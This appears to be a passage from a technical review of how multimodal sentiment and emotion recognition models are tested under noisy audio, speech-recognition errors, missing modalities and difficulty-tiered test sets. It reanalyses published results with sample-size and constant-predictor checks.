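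The paper gives no scores for the same models on clean clips, so it is unknown how much blur lowers scores. The drop is probably small, because the average of 79.3% on blurred MOSI clips is within the 77.0% to 84.3% range that eleven models reached on clean MOSI clips in *M-SENA*. The blur widens up to a setting of 10 and the white noise gets louder up to an amplitude of 0.10, but no common scale shows that these are equally severe. A tester who stopped at quieter noise would have found a smaller gap between blur and noise.

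Even so, losing 15 points to noisy audio is a lot, because these models barely need audio. *TMDC* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists MOSI results for two of the same models, MMIN and GCNet, with every combination of modalities. Without audio, MMIN's accuracy falls from 84.6% to 83.8%, and GCNet's from 85.2% to 84.3%. Yuan and colleagues measured 62.9% and 64.2% under white noise, so noisy audio appears to be far worse than no audio.

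A likely reason is that OpenVNA's tests, according to a footnote in the paper, also include the speech-recognition errors that audio noise causes. The model therefore gets a wrong transcript along with distorted audio. The scores fit this explanation. In the list by Zhuang and colleagues, MMIN scores 60.4% and GCNet 62.0% with audio and video but no text, close to what they score under white noise. Averaged over the severities, the noisy transcripts were little more useful than no transcript.

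Two differences weaken the comparison. Zhuang and colleagues used different features, and they removed the audio in training as well as in testing, so their models had learned to do without it. Distorted sound features might also directly cause errors in a model trained on normal audio. Adding noise to the audio while keeping the human transcript would separate this effect from that of transcription errors, but Yuan and colleagues do not report that test. They also name only an English speech recogniser, so it is unclear how they transcribed the Mandarin clips in CH-SIMS v2. The same gap appears on MOSI, which is in English, and this suggests that a language mismatch is not the main cause.

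### Speech-recognition errors on MOSI

Other researchers have tested errors in the text alone by replacing MOSI's human transcripts with a speech recogniser's output, without adding noise to the audio. They measure transcript quality by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The average MOSI clip has 12 words, so three mistakes in a clip of that length give a rate of 25%.

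*Incorporating End-to-End Speech Recognition Models for Sentiment Analysis* (2019), an early test, groups MOSI clips by the share of characters that the speech recogniser got wrong. Sentiment accuracy stayed above 70% even when that share was 20% to 30%.

Wu and colleagues found larger losses. They transcribed MOSI with SpeechBrain and with commercial services from IBM and the Chinese company iFlytek, then ran Self-MM, a leading model at the time, on each version. Their accuracy figures exclude neutral clips.

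| Transcript | Word error rate | Clips with a misheard sentiment word | Two-class accuracy | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0% | 0% | 84.0% | 0.725 |
| iFlytek | 23.9% | 10.6% | 81.2% | 0.788 |
| IBM | 29.7% | 17.6% | 78.6% | 0.857 |
| SpeechBrain | 37.5% | 26.5% | 74.9% | 0.910 |

Wu and colleagues mainly blame the misheard sentiment words. In the IBM version, Self-MM misclassified 29.9% of the test clips with such an error and 15.8% of the others. The second figure is close to its 16.0% error on human transcripts, which suggests that mistakes in the remaining words did little harm. If 17.6% of test clips had a misheard sentiment word, however, these rates would give an overall error of 18.3%, while the accuracy in the table implies 21.4%. Either the test clips contain more of these errors than the dataset as a whole, or the breakdown comes from a different training run.

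They also built a repair step that finds where a sentiment word probably belongs and uses the voice and face to choose among likely words. In one clip it recovered the sense of "cool" from a transcript that read "cruel". Over the whole test set it raised Self-MM's accuracy by at most 1.1 points, so most of the loss remained.

Newer recognisers have removed most of the loss, at least on clear speech. Li, Bell and Lai (2024), in *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Transcripts*, compared eleven recognisers on MOSI, including five sizes of OpenAI's Whisper. Their sentiment model receives only the transcript, so it cannot use audio or video to make up for a wrong word. The table shows eight of their twelve conditions.

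| Transcript | Word error rate | Two-class accuracy | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0% | 82.5% | 0.897 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 18.7% | 82.0% | 0.856 |
| Whisper medium | 19.0% | 83.2% | 0.867 |
| Whisper small | 21.8% | 82.0% | 0.900 |
| Whisper tiny | 27.3% | 79.3% | 0.955 |
| HuBERT large | 28.9% | 76.8% | 0.994 |
| WavLM base-plus | 41.6% | 69.8% | 1.135 |
| wav2vec2 base | 41.8% | 72.4% | 1.122 |

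With the three larger Whisper models, accuracy is within a point, or about five clips, of the result for human transcripts. Whisper medium gets roughly one word in five wrong and still scores slightly higher than the human transcripts, probably because word error rate counts every mistake equally. Whisper often skips hesitations such as "um", and if the human transcript includes them, each one counts as an error but doesn't affect the sentiment. A gap of five clips is too small to need the further explanation from Li and colleagues, who think some misheard words may even help by pointing towards the right label.

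In the bottom two rows, WavLM and wav2vec2 base have almost the same word error rate, but their accuracy differs by 2.6 points. Accuracy therefore depends on which words a recogniser gets wrong as well as how many.

Li and colleagues planned to include MELD, a dataset of scenes from *Friends*, but dropped it because the recognisers' word error rates were nearly double those on the other datasets. The rates on MELD ranged from 30% for Whisper large-v2 to 64% for wav2vec2 base, and they considered sentiment analysis on such transcripts impractical. Their favourable results therefore come only from recordings that a recogniser already handles fairly well.

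A second modality can reduce the loss in accuracy, depending on the data. On IEMOCAP, which consists of acted dialogues, the worst transcript lowered the text-only model's accuracy by 10.4 points. Adding audio cut that loss to between 3.5 and 4.4 points, depending on how the model combined the two. On MOSI, audio gave no significant improvement, which Li and colleagues attribute to the strength of the text and to voices that express little emotion.

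These results also affect how to read the OpenVNA figures, because Yuan and colleagues used a recogniser from the wav2vec2 family. On MOSI with no noise added, the four wav2vec2 models that Li and colleagues tried had word error rates between 27% and 42%, and the text-only model lost between 4 and 10 points with them. Part of the damage in the white-noise and park-sound tests may therefore come from an old recogniser. A newer one would probably narrow the gap between audio noise and blur, but it is uncertain by how much, because Li and colleagues tested Whisper on MOSI's original soundtracks, without park sounds mixed in.

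### Noisy-input results from 2026

Two model papers from 2026 went back to feature-level noise. Jiang and colleagues tested eight models on MOSI and MOSEI at intensities of 1, 5 and 10. They corrupted audio and video features only at test time, and each clip had a 50% chance of being affected. They corrupted text in the training clips as well, a practice discussed in a later section. Half the clips kept their transcript, and in the other half each token had a probability of s / 10 of being replaced by another, where s is the intensity. The table shows two-class accuracy on MOSI with Gaussian noise, in per cent. RCE is their own model.

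| Model | Clean | Intensity 1 | Intensity 5 | Intensity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCE | 89.3 | 87.0 | 80.8 | 72.8 |
| KAN-MCP | 88.9 | 85.8 | 77.7 | 42.3 |
| OMIB | 88.9 | 83.5 | 79.1 | 43.1 |
| ITHP | 88.4 | 86.1 | 79.2 | 69.3 |
| QMF | 88.4 | 86.4 | 77.6 | 68.1 |
| HME | 88.1 | 86.6 | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| PML | 88.1 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 44.1 |
| C-MIB | 87.3 | 85.7 | 76.2 | 42.0 |

The eight models score within two points of each other on clean clips, but their scores span 31 points at intensity 10. Two of the three models that score best on clean clips are among the four that collapse.

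The collapse is weaker evidence about the effect of noise than it seems. KAN-MCP's accuracy of 42.29% and weighted F1 of 25.14% are exactly the scores of a model that calls every clip positive when 42.29% of the clips are. The other three models nearly fit the same pattern. Yet all four score between 65% and 68% under salt-and-pepper noise at intensity 10, where the text is corrupted by the same method. ITHP gives one answer for every clip at the mildest level of salt-and-pepper noise but reaches 61.8% at the most severe. When a model fails under light noise but copes with heavy noise, a bad training run is the more likely cause. Jiang and colleagues report the variation over five training runs only for RCE on complete, clean input, so readers cannot tell from the table how often such failures occur.

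At intensity 10, half the clips still have an intact transcript, and on those RCE should score about 89.0%, as it does with clean text alone. In the other half every token is wrong, and answering "negative" each time would be right for 57.7% of those clips. The average of the two is 73.4%, close to RCE's actual scores of 72.8% with Gaussian noise and 73.4% with salt-and-pepper noise. The most severe test therefore mainly measures how many transcripts the tester destroyed.

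The ranking also depends on the type and level of noise. QMF has the best clean accuracy on MOSEI, 87.4%, but the worst of the eight models under the mildest salt-and-pepper noise, 83.7%. RCE is the best at intensities 1 and 10 and the worst at intensity 5. Most of these gaps are a point or two, so a claim that one model is "more robust to noise" than another needs to specify the type and level.

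To test noise and missing modalities together, Zhuang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the features in training, validation and testing, and averaged accuracy over the seven possible sets of available modalities. They compared their model, TMDC, with MoMKE, which was designed for missing modalities.

| Dataset and model | No noise | Intensity 5 | Intensity 10 | Intensity 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
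| MOSI, TMDC | 77.6 | 68.4 | 60.8 | 53.0 |
| MOSI, MoMKE | 77.1 | 55.9 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
| MOSEI, TMDC | 81.2 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| MOSEI, MoMKE | 80.4 | 71.0 | 61.2 | 59.4 |

On MOSI, TMDC and MoMKE are 0.6 points apart without noise and 12.5 points apart at intensity 5. Someone choosing between them on the noise-free scores would have had almost no hint of the larger gap. The comparison favours TMDC, since Zhuang and colleagues built it to remove noise, while MoMKE was designed for clean input. At intensity 20, both models score below the 57.7% that always answering "negative" would score on MOSI with neutral clips left out, so the difference between them there is meaningless.

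An intensity of 10 in this table differs from an intensity of 10 in Jiang and colleagues' work. They set the noise according to the spread of each clip's features, and the conference paper on TMDC doesn't mention doing this.

### The MER challenges

MER is a yearly series of competitions in multimodal emotion recognition that began in 2023. The 2023 and 2024 editions each had a track for noisy clips, which gave teams a shared test of performance on noisy data. The latest edition, *MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026), has no such track. Its four tracks cover a listener's emotions, free choice of emotion words, people's preferences between two descriptions of an emotion, and emotion recognition from brain signals. The organisers describe the series as moving from fixed emotion labels towards richer descriptions.

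The listener track, MER-Cross, is relevant to noise even though its clips are uncorrupted. Each test clip shows one person while another speaks, and the task is to name the emotion of the person on screen. The sound and transcript are intact, but they come from the speaker. A product would face the same problem if its camera focused on someone who wasn't speaking in a meeting.

Lian and colleagues trained baseline models on 9,395 clips in which the visible person is the speaker, then tested them on 574 listener clips with six possible emotions, where the visible person is listening. The scores are weighted F1, in per cent, and those in the speaker column come from cross-validation on the training clips.

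| Input | Speaker's emotion | Listener's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Best audio features for speakers | 76.5 | 35.3 |
| Best video features | 65.3 | 58.9 |
| Audio, text and video combined | 80.9 | 57.4 |

The combined model scores more than four points above the best single modality for speakers, but slightly below video alone for listeners. The audio score is 41 points lower for listeners than for speakers. The video score is six points lower even though the picture shows the right person, so listeners may also be harder to read.

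## Test sets divided into easy, difficult, noisy and missing-modality clips

The tests described so far mostly damage existing benchmark clips. A researcher can instead collect new clips, sort them into difficulty tiers such as "easy" or "noisy", and score a model on each tier. These scores can reveal a weakness that an average hides, if the tiers are clearly defined and contain enough clips. M-SENA, the platform on which Mao and colleagues trained the eleven models whose clean scores appear in the first section, includes such a test.

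### The M-SENA test

Mao and colleagues call their test set a generalization ability test because its clips come from outside the models' training data. Of the 129 clips, 46 come from films and TV, 45 from variety shows and 38 from vlogs. The researchers balanced the set by gender and source and sorted the clips into five types.

| Type | English clips | Chinese clips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 | 14 | 26 |
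| Common | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Difficult | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Noise | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Missing | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| All | 61 | 68 | 129 |

The paper illustrates three of the types, with one English and one Chinese clip for each.

- **Difficult:** A woman in an English vlog says "I really think she just wanted love and to be loved and", and the clip has a negative label. In the Chinese vlog a man tells someone, roughly, that it suits them better, and this label is negative too.
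- **Noise:** A woman in an English TV scene says "I already lost my family once!" over environmental noise. In the Chinese scene a man argues over background music that standing still will cost the fewest casualties. Both labels are negative.
- **Missing:** Both clips have lost their video. A woman on a Chinese variety show says that for him she is simply not enough, which is negative. A man on an English show speaks an unfinished sentence about working through something, which is neutral.

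Mao and colleagues give no criterion for easy, common or difficult, so another team could not sort new clips the same way. The two difficult clips printed in the paper both have fairly warm words and a negative label, so "difficult" may partly mean that the words are misleading, but two clips are too few to confirm that.

On the project's web page, Mao and colleagues say the platform is for demonstration and recommend two separate toolkits for careful research. They don't mention the 129 clips there.

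### Results on the English clips

The researchers tested four models they had trained on MOSI. TFN is the Tensor Fusion Network described earlier. GMFN, the Graph Memory Fusion Network, can change how it combines the modalities as a clip proceeds. MISA separates what the three modalities have in common from what is specific to each. BERT-MAG feeds audio and video into the layers of BERT, where they adjust the representation of each word. All four used BERT for the text, a standard set of voice measurements called eGeMAPS for the audio, and facial landmarks and muscle movements for the video.

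The paper has results only for the English clips, which are fewer than half of the set. The table shows two-class accuracy in per cent. Its top row shows each model's score on the ordinary MOSI test set.

| Clips | TFN | GMFN | MISA | BERT-MAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSI test set | 76.74 | 78.23 | 84.06 | 83.69 |
| All new English clips | 70.0 | 71.7 | 63.3 | 71.7 |
| Easy | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 66.7 |
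| Common | 71.4 | 85.7 | 71.4 | 78.6 |
| Difficult | 69.2 | 61.5 | 53.9 | 84.6 |
| Noise | 60.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Missing | 63.6 | 81.8 | 63.6 | 63.6 |

Every model does worse on the new clips than on MOSI. TFN loses about 7 points, while MISA loses nearly 21 and goes from the best of the four to the worst. Mao and colleagues conclude that the models perform worse in real-world scenarios than on the original test set, especially on noisy or incomplete clips, and that a "noisy modality feature is worse than none at all."

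### What sixty clips can support

The percentages imply that each group has only a few clips. In the easy row, 83.3, 75.0 and 66.7 are 10, 9 and 8 correct answers out of 12. The other rows fit 14 common, 13 difficult, 10 noisy and 11 missing-modality clips, and the overall scores fit the total of 60. The set has 61 English clips, and the one not counted is in the missing-modality group. It is probably the neutral clip with the unfinished sentence, since two-class accuracy often leaves out neutral clips. Mao and colleagues did not publish these counts or any of the calculations in the rest of this subsection, all of which start from their table.

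These results are weak evidence for the claim that noise harms accuracy more than a missing modality does. TFN got 6 of 10 noisy clips right and 7 of 11 clips with a missing modality. The 95% intervals for its true accuracy are almost the same, at about 31% to 83% on noisy clips and 35% to 85% on missing-modality clips, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. GMFN has the largest gap, with 5 of 10 against 9 of 11. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that unlikely would still occur about 18% of the time if noise and a missing modality were equally harmful.

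All four models score lower on the noisy clips, but noise may not be the cause. They were all tested on the same 21 clips, so a few hard sentences in the noisy group would lower all four scores. The groups also contain different sentences, spoken by different people. To isolate the effect of noise, a tester would need noisy and missing-modality versions of the same clip.

The test may also be comparing different modalities. Both of the printed noise clips have noisy sound, and both of the printed missing clips lack video. If the other clips are similar, the test compares noisy audio with missing video, and most of these models perform only slightly worse without video. The M-SENA test therefore does not establish the claim, though it could still be true. The OpenVNA results in the previous section, from much larger test sets, suggest that noisy audio is worse than no audio when the noise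 also spoils the transcript.

MISA's drop is less likely to be due to chance. It got 38 of the 60 clips right, and the 95% interval for that is about 51% to 74%, well below its 84.06% on MOSI. BERT-MAG's interval, 59% to 82%, just excludes its MOSI score. For TFN and GMFN, the MOSI score lies inside the interval, so chance alone could explain their drops.

MISA may not really be the worst of the four on such clips, because it is only five clips behind GMFN and BERT-MAG. The evidence that MISA is worse than GMFN would be strongest if GMFN was right on every clip that MISA got right, and on five more. Even then, a paired test gives a probability of about 6% that two equally good models would differ by at least that much. The data do show that MISA's lead on MOSI did not carry over to these clips.

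Scores also don't always fall as the clips get harder. BERT-MAG classifies 11 of 13 difficult clips correctly (84.6%) but only 8 of 12 easy ones (66.7%), and a single easy clip changes its score by more than eight points. GMFN does best on the common clips, so only TFN and MISA follow the expected order from easy to difficult. With tiers this small, these results could be chance. They could also mean that the clips Mao and colleagues consider easy are not the easiest for a model.

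Three of the four models score lower on the easy clips than on MOSI, although for GMFN the difference is less than one clip. Averaged over the models, accuracy is 80.7% on MOSI, 73.1% on the easy, common and difficult clips together, and 69.2% on all 60 clips. About two thirds of the average drop from MOSI therefore remains when the noisy and incomplete clips are left out.

Part of that loss probably comes from the change of material. MOSI consists of YouTube reviews, mostly of films, and these contain few lines like "I already lost my family once!", a character's outburst in a drama. The three tiers also include clips that Mao and colleagues chose because they were difficult, which would lower the average on any material. They also don't report how many clips are positive or negative, so it is unclear what a model that gave the same answer for every clip would score. All five of the non-neutral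 clips they print are negative.

### Defining difficulty by human disagreement

The M-SENA tiers are based on the test builders' judgement. This is quick, and experienced researchers may well pick clips that matter in practice, but nobody else can check the sorting. Later tests sort clips by rules instead.

One rule is to call a clip difficult if people disagree about it. Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, took 200 utterances from each of four dialogue datasets, including IEMOCAP and MELD. Four people chose one emotion for each utterance, and the dataset's own label counted as a fifth label. The researchers grouped the utterances by how many of the five labels matched, from 5/5 to 1/5.

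Agreement was strong in only 35% of cases, and most of those were neutral. Fear, disgust and sadness mostly fell into the groups with less agreement. Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as the Krippendorff's alpha quoted for MOSI, averaged 0.43 on MELD, 0.27 on IEMOCAP and 0.14 on EmoryNLP, another dataset drawn from *Friends*. Agreement may have been highest on MELD partly because the annotators had multimodal information for it. If so, an utterance's difficulty depends partly on which modalities the annotators received.

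Disagreement also limits the score a model can reach. If three of an utterance's five labels match, and the dataset's label is equally likely to be any of the five, a model that always gives the majority answer will match the dataset's label 60% of the time, and no other answer does better. If only two match, the ceiling is 40%. A low score in such a tier may not be much evidence of how good the model is.

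Ben Khalifa and colleagues therefore also tried a looser rule, which counts an answer as correct if at least one person chose it. Under this rule, eight language models scored between 79% and 93% on MELD. But the rule makes the most ambiguous utterances easy to get right. If all five labels for an utterance differ, five of MELD's seven emotions count as correct, and a random guess would be right 71% of the time.

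Several people rated each clip in sentiment datasets, so testers could sort these clips in the same way. But they would need the individual ratings, because an average doesn't show whether the raters disagreed. In CH-SIMS, an average of zero can come from five neutral votes, or from two positive votes, two negative votes and one neutral vote.

### Defining difficulty by model error

Another rule is to call a clip difficult if a model struggles with it. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition* (2025) builds two sets of hard images, EmoSet-Hard and FI-Hard, from a model's predictions and their probabilities. Many of these images contain elements that are unusual or that people would normally associate with a different emotion. The method takes very little effort and works on any labelled dataset.

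When a model's errors define the difficult clips, the results depend on which model is used. Suppose models A and B are each wrong on 20 of 100 clips, and 12 of those clips are the same. If A's errors define the difficult set, A scores 0% on it and B scores 40%. On the 80 easy clips, A scores 100% and B scores 90%. B looks far more robust, even though both models are 80% accurate overall.

A model's apparent error may also come from a wrong label. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of the emotions that images evoke, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 whether each image's original label was plausible. At least one model judged the label implausible for 5,279 of roughly 21,200 images, about a quarter. People then voted on those images again, choosing from eight emotions, and the benchmark also includes 5,065 images whose labels all three models had accepted. Putting the disputed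 images straight into a hard tier would have mixed hard images with wrongly labelled ones.

### Defining difficulty by conflict between modalities

A clip can also be difficult because of modality conflict, where the words suggest one sentiment and the face or voice another, as in sarcasm. CH-SIMS has separate ratings for each modality. Using these, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *To Fuse or to Drop?*, call a conflict severe if the rating of any single modality has the opposite polarity to the rating of the full clip, and benign otherwise. This divides the 457 test clips into 149 severe and 308 benign. The table shows accuracy in per cent. DCR, their own model, chooses for each clip whether to combine the modalities or rely on one.

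| Model | Benign (308 clips) | Severe (149 clips) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMML | 59.2 | 40.2 | 19.0 |
| TelME | 61.8 | 41.5 | 20.3 |
| FacialMMT | 58.9 | 44.1 | 14.8 |
| DCR | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |

All four gaps are at least three times their standard error, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. DCR has the highest accuracy on both groups but also the widest gap between them, so its better handling of conflicts did not narrow the gap between conflicting clips and the rest.

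The label "benign conflict" is misleading, though, because the rule also puts every clip whose modalities agree in this group. The comparison is therefore between clips with a clear contradiction and all the others. *EmoMM* (2026), a benchmark for large language models discussed further in a later section, separates conflicting clips from fully aligned ones.

Scores can also depend on which modality conflicts with the true emotion. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CA-MER, a set of 1,500 film and TV clips in three equal groups. In the consistent group, picture and sound express the same emotion. In the video-aligned group only the picture matches the true emotion, and in the audio-aligned group only the sound does. Emotion-LLaMA, a language model trained for emotion recognition, scored 59.2% on the consistent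 clips, 59.9% on the audio-aligned clips and 47.7% on the video-aligned clips. Its score fell only when the sound was misleading, and a single "conflict" tier would have hidden this reliance on audio by averaging the two groups.

Han and colleagues had GPT-4o label the picture and the sound separately, and Emotion-LLaMA label the full clip. They assigned a clip to a group if at least two of the three labels matched. Three people checked the labels, which reduces the effect of model errors. But Emotion-LLaMA was also one of the models tested, so the final labels may still reflect some of its own judgements.

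### A 2026 test that combines rules

Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026) set out written criteria for easy, medium and hard clips in *E3mo-Bench*, a benchmark that covers both the emotions people express in a video and the emotions it evokes in viewers. The tiers apply to the larger part of the benchmark. Of its 2,141 videos, about 50% are easy, 20% medium and 30% hard.

For the easy tier, they measured how closely related a video's emotion words are. Several AI models first listed the words that fit each video. A published dictionary gives every word a score for valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how energetic) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). The spread of a video's words is

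D = average over the words of [0.50 × (v − v̄)² + 0.35 × (a − ā)² + 0.15 × (d − d̄)²],

where v, a and d are a word's three scores and v̄, ā and d̄ are the averages for that video. Take two invented videos with two words each. "Happy" and "cheerful" might have valences of 1.5 and 1.3, arousals of 0.5 and 0.7 and equal dominance, so D is about 0.01. "Joyful" and "sad" might have valences of 1.5 and −1.5, arousals of 0.5 and −0.5 and equal dominance, so D is about 1.2. Gao and colleagues ranked the candidate videos by D and took the lowest until they had filled half of the set.

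For the hard tier, GPT-5.4 looked for videos in which picture and sound point to different emotions, and checked that the combined interpretation still made sense. The researchers then favoured videos that scored highly on a five-point scale for how far the modalities diverge, how much the answer depends on both of them, and how well the visible and audible evidence supports that answer. People confirmed that the retained videos were plausible.

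Gao and colleagues added the medium videos last, to balance the range of emotions in the set, so these videos may not lie between the easy and hard ones in difficulty. Easy depends on the spread of the emotion words and hard on conflict between picture and sound, so those two tiers aren't opposite ends of one scale either. Other teams could still apply these rules to new videos, which they can't do with the M-SENA tiers. The result tables break scores down by task, type of emotion and emotional dimension, but not by tier, so they don't show whether models score lower on the hard videos. GPT-5.4 is also one of the models tested, the same problem as with Emotion-LLaMA in CA-MER.

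Human disagreement and conflict between human ratings of separate modalities are the safest of these definitions for comparing models, because they don't use a model to sort the clips. Conflict is more useful for multimodal sentiment analysis, since it identifies the clips where voice and face should matter most. However, MOSI and MOSEI lack separate ratings for each modality, so a tester would have to collect them first.

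### How many clips a tier needs

A tier needs enough clips for a real difference to stand out from chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is p₁ on easy clips and p₂ on difficult ones. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. The number of clips needed in each tier is then about

n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

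For a fall from 80% to 70%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37 and the squared gap is 0.01, so each tier needs about 290 clips. A fall from 70% to 60% needs about 350 because scores nearer 50% vary more. Larger falls need far fewer clips, and about 80 per tier are enough for a fall from 80% to 60%.

The table uses the same formula in reverse to show the smallest fall from 80% that each test would have an 80% chance of detecting. The formula is only a rough guide for M-SENA because it assumes larger samples.

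| Test | Groups compared | Clips | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, English | Easy and difficult | 12 and 13 | about 48 points |
| Yu, Chen and colleagues | Benign and severe conflict | 308 and 149 | about 13 points |
| Han and colleagues | Audio-aligned and video-aligned | 500 and 500 | about 8 points |
| Gao and colleagues | Easy and hard | about 1,070 and 640 | about 6 points |

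A model's score would have to fall from 80% on the easy M-SENA clips to about 32% on the difficult ones for the test to reliably detect the drop. Detecting a 10-point gap with five equal tiers would take about 1,450 clips in one language. MOSI has 686 test clips, or about 137 per tier, which is enough to detect a drop of about 15 points. MOSEI's 4,659 test clips would be enough to detect a 10-point gap if someone sorted them into tiers.

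Comparing how much two models' accuracy drops between tiers takes more clips than showing that one tier is harder than another. Showing that one model falls from 80% to 60% while another falls only to 70% would take about 600 clips per tier if the two models' errors were unrelated. Models often fail on the same clips, which reduces that number somewhat. Many of the conclusions that researchers want from tiered tests depend on comparing models in this way, including the conclusion that MISA is less robust than its rivals.

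Testing for noise and missing modalities takes fewer clips if each clip is scored twice, once clean and once damaged. The sentence, speaker and label stay the same, and only the clips on which the model's answer changes between right and wrong affect the result. If the damage spoils 12% of the answers and accidentally corrects 2%, accuracy falls by 10 points, and about 110 clips are enough to detect the fall. If the damage spoils 15% and corrects 5%, the fall is the same but the test needs about 155 clips. This method works only for faults that testers add themselves. A film scene with music already mixed into its soundtrack has no clean version to compare it with, unless the tester can get the separate recordings.

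## Dependence on text and what it does to test scores

Text dominance means that a model relies far more on the words than on the voice or face. To measure it, researchers remove one modality at a time from a trained model's test clips and compare how far the score falls. Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, did this on MOSI with MISA, one of the four models in the M-SENA test. The score dropped sharply when they removed the text, but removing the audio or the video made no statistically significant difference.

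A test like this measures what one trained model uses. The model may ignore useful evidence in the voice and face, so the test doesn't measure how much sentiment they convey. Replacing the words with zeros can also lower the score simply because a model trained only on complete clips was never given such input. Training a separate model on each modality avoids both problems, and results from such models appear below.

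### Damaging the text in 30% of the clips

Hazarika and colleagues then tested five well-known models from 2019 to 2021 on MOSI and MOSEI. Three of them (MISA, Self-MM and MMIM) condense the transcript into a vector before combining it with the other modalities. In a random 30% of the test clips, they either set that vector to zero, to imitate missing text, or added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, to imitate noisy text. In BBFN and MulT they made the same changes earlier, to the word features. They left the audio and video intact and averaged three runs. The table shows F1 on MOSI in per cent and the falls in percentage points.

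| Model | Clean F1 | Fall with zeroed text | Fall with noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISA | 82.40 | 11.53 | 9.96 |
| BBFN | 83.12 | 10.55 | 8.58 |
| Self-MM | 85.61 | 11.74 | 8.35 |
| MMIM | 86.02 | 9.37 | 9.55 |
| MulT | 82.25 | 12.17 | 8.99 |

MISA's figure for noisy text comes from the paper's appendix because two of MISA's rows appear to be swapped in the main table. On MOSEI, zeroing the text cut F1 by 6.6 to 10.6 points, and noise in the text cut it by 8.0 to 9.6 points.

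A fall of about ten points understates the harm to the damaged clips, because the other 70% were intact. If all of MISA's loss came from the damaged 30%, its score on those clips fell by about 11.53 / 0.3 = 38 points, from 82% to about 44%. This estimate is rough because F1 is not a simple average over clips, and the appendix suggests that it is on the high side. With 5%, 10% and 15% of the clips zeroed, MISA lost 1.18, 2.19 and 3.99 points, which by the same calculation is between 22 and 27 points on the affected clips. In all five models, the loss from zeroing 30% of the clips was more than twice the loss from zeroing 15%, although with randomly chosen clips it should roughly double. The particular clips drawn may explain this.

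Correlation offers a way to check whether the models still got anything from the voice and face. Suppose that a model gives its average output for every clip without text and its usual output for the rest. If a share q of the clips has lost its text, the correlation with human ratings falls from r to

r × √(1 − q).

For q = 0.3, that is a fall of 16%. The actual falls on MOSI after zeroing were 17% for MISA and BBFN, 15% for MMIM and MulT, and 12% for Self-MM. So on the damaged clips, MISA and BBFN did no better than a model that always gives the same answer, and Self-MM did slightly better.

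Noisy text lowered the correlation more than zeroed text did in all five models (by 0.15 to 0.30, compared with 0.10 to 0.13), but it lowered F1 less in four of them. A likely reason is that zeroed text produces a nearly constant output, while a random vector can produce an extreme one. Extreme outputs greatly reduce the correlation, but F1 depends only on whether the sign is right.

Hazarika and colleagues damaged only the text, on the grounds that the models depend on it most, so these figures don't show what noisy audio or video would do. They also tried a training remedy, which the next section covers.

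### Text alone against audio and video alone

The largest comparison of this kind is the fixed-protocol test in MissMAC-Bench. Lin and colleagues trained 27 methods, 26 of which have scores on MOSI. They tested each method on complete clips, on text alone, and on audio and video without text, using the same trained weights each time. The text features came from BERT, and the audio and video features came from ImageBind, a Meta model that represents sound and images in a common format. Each score is an average over ten random seeds. The table shows F1 on MOSI, in per cent, for seven methods. The last column shows the correlation for audio and video alone.

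| Method | All three | Text alone | Audio and video alone | Correlation without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMT | 84.8 | 85.2 | 42.3 | 0.054 |
| GMD | 85.4 | 86.0 | 49.1 | 0.098 |
| MissModal | 86.0 | 84.4 | 25.1 | 0.043 |
| LNLN | 84.3 | 83.5 | 48.7 | 0.076 |
| TFR-Net | 86.3 | 84.5 | 58.0 | 0.121 |
| GCNet | 85.8 | 85.0 | 57.2 | 0.385 |
| IMDer | 85.7 | 84.4 | 55.1 | 0.386 |

ALMT scores slightly higher with text alone than with all three modalities. Across the 26 methods, adding audio and video to text raises F1 by an average of 0.7 points, or about five clips. Seven methods gain nothing or lose a little. One of them, NIAT, has identical scores with and without audio and video on all twelve measures across the four datasets. Either its predictions don't depend on audio or video, or someone entered the same row twice.

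Some of this dependence is deliberate. BBFN pairs the text with the audio and the text with the video, but never the audio with the video. Zhang and colleagues built LNLN on the assumption that language is the dominant modality. It estimates how complete the transcript is, as a number w between 0 and 1, and uses the audio and video to make a substitute for the missing part. The model then works with

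w × text features + (1 − w) × substitute features.

LNLN's substitute for text is meant to take over when the text is missing. In Lin and colleagues' test on MOSI, it hardly helped, and the model's correlation was only 0.076.

With audio and video alone, the methods do better on MOSEI, where 13 of the 26 reach an F1 above 70%. The predictions of P-RMF, one of the best, have a correlation with human ratings of 0.459 on those inputs, 0.766 on text alone and 0.775 on all three. The voices and faces in MOSEI therefore contain a fair amount of information about sentiment, but it adds almost nothing once the model has the words.

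### The scores of a constant predictor

ALMT, BBFN, MTMD and NIAT all have an F1 of 42.3% in the test with audio and video alone on MOSI. MissModal's 25.1% also appears for MCTN when it uses a larger language model. Such different methods are unlikely to get identical scores by chance. Both numbers are what a constant predictor, which gives the same answer for every clip, would score.

Checking this requires the number of positive and negative clips in the MOSI test set, which can be worked out from the results Li and colleagues published with their model Senti-iFusion. In their test, a model called DMD has an accuracy of 42.23% and an F1 of 25.07% when given only audio and video. LNLN has an accuracy of 57.77% and an F1 of 42.31% when given only audio. The two accuracies add up to 100%, as they would if DMD always predicted "positive" and LNLN always predicted "negative".

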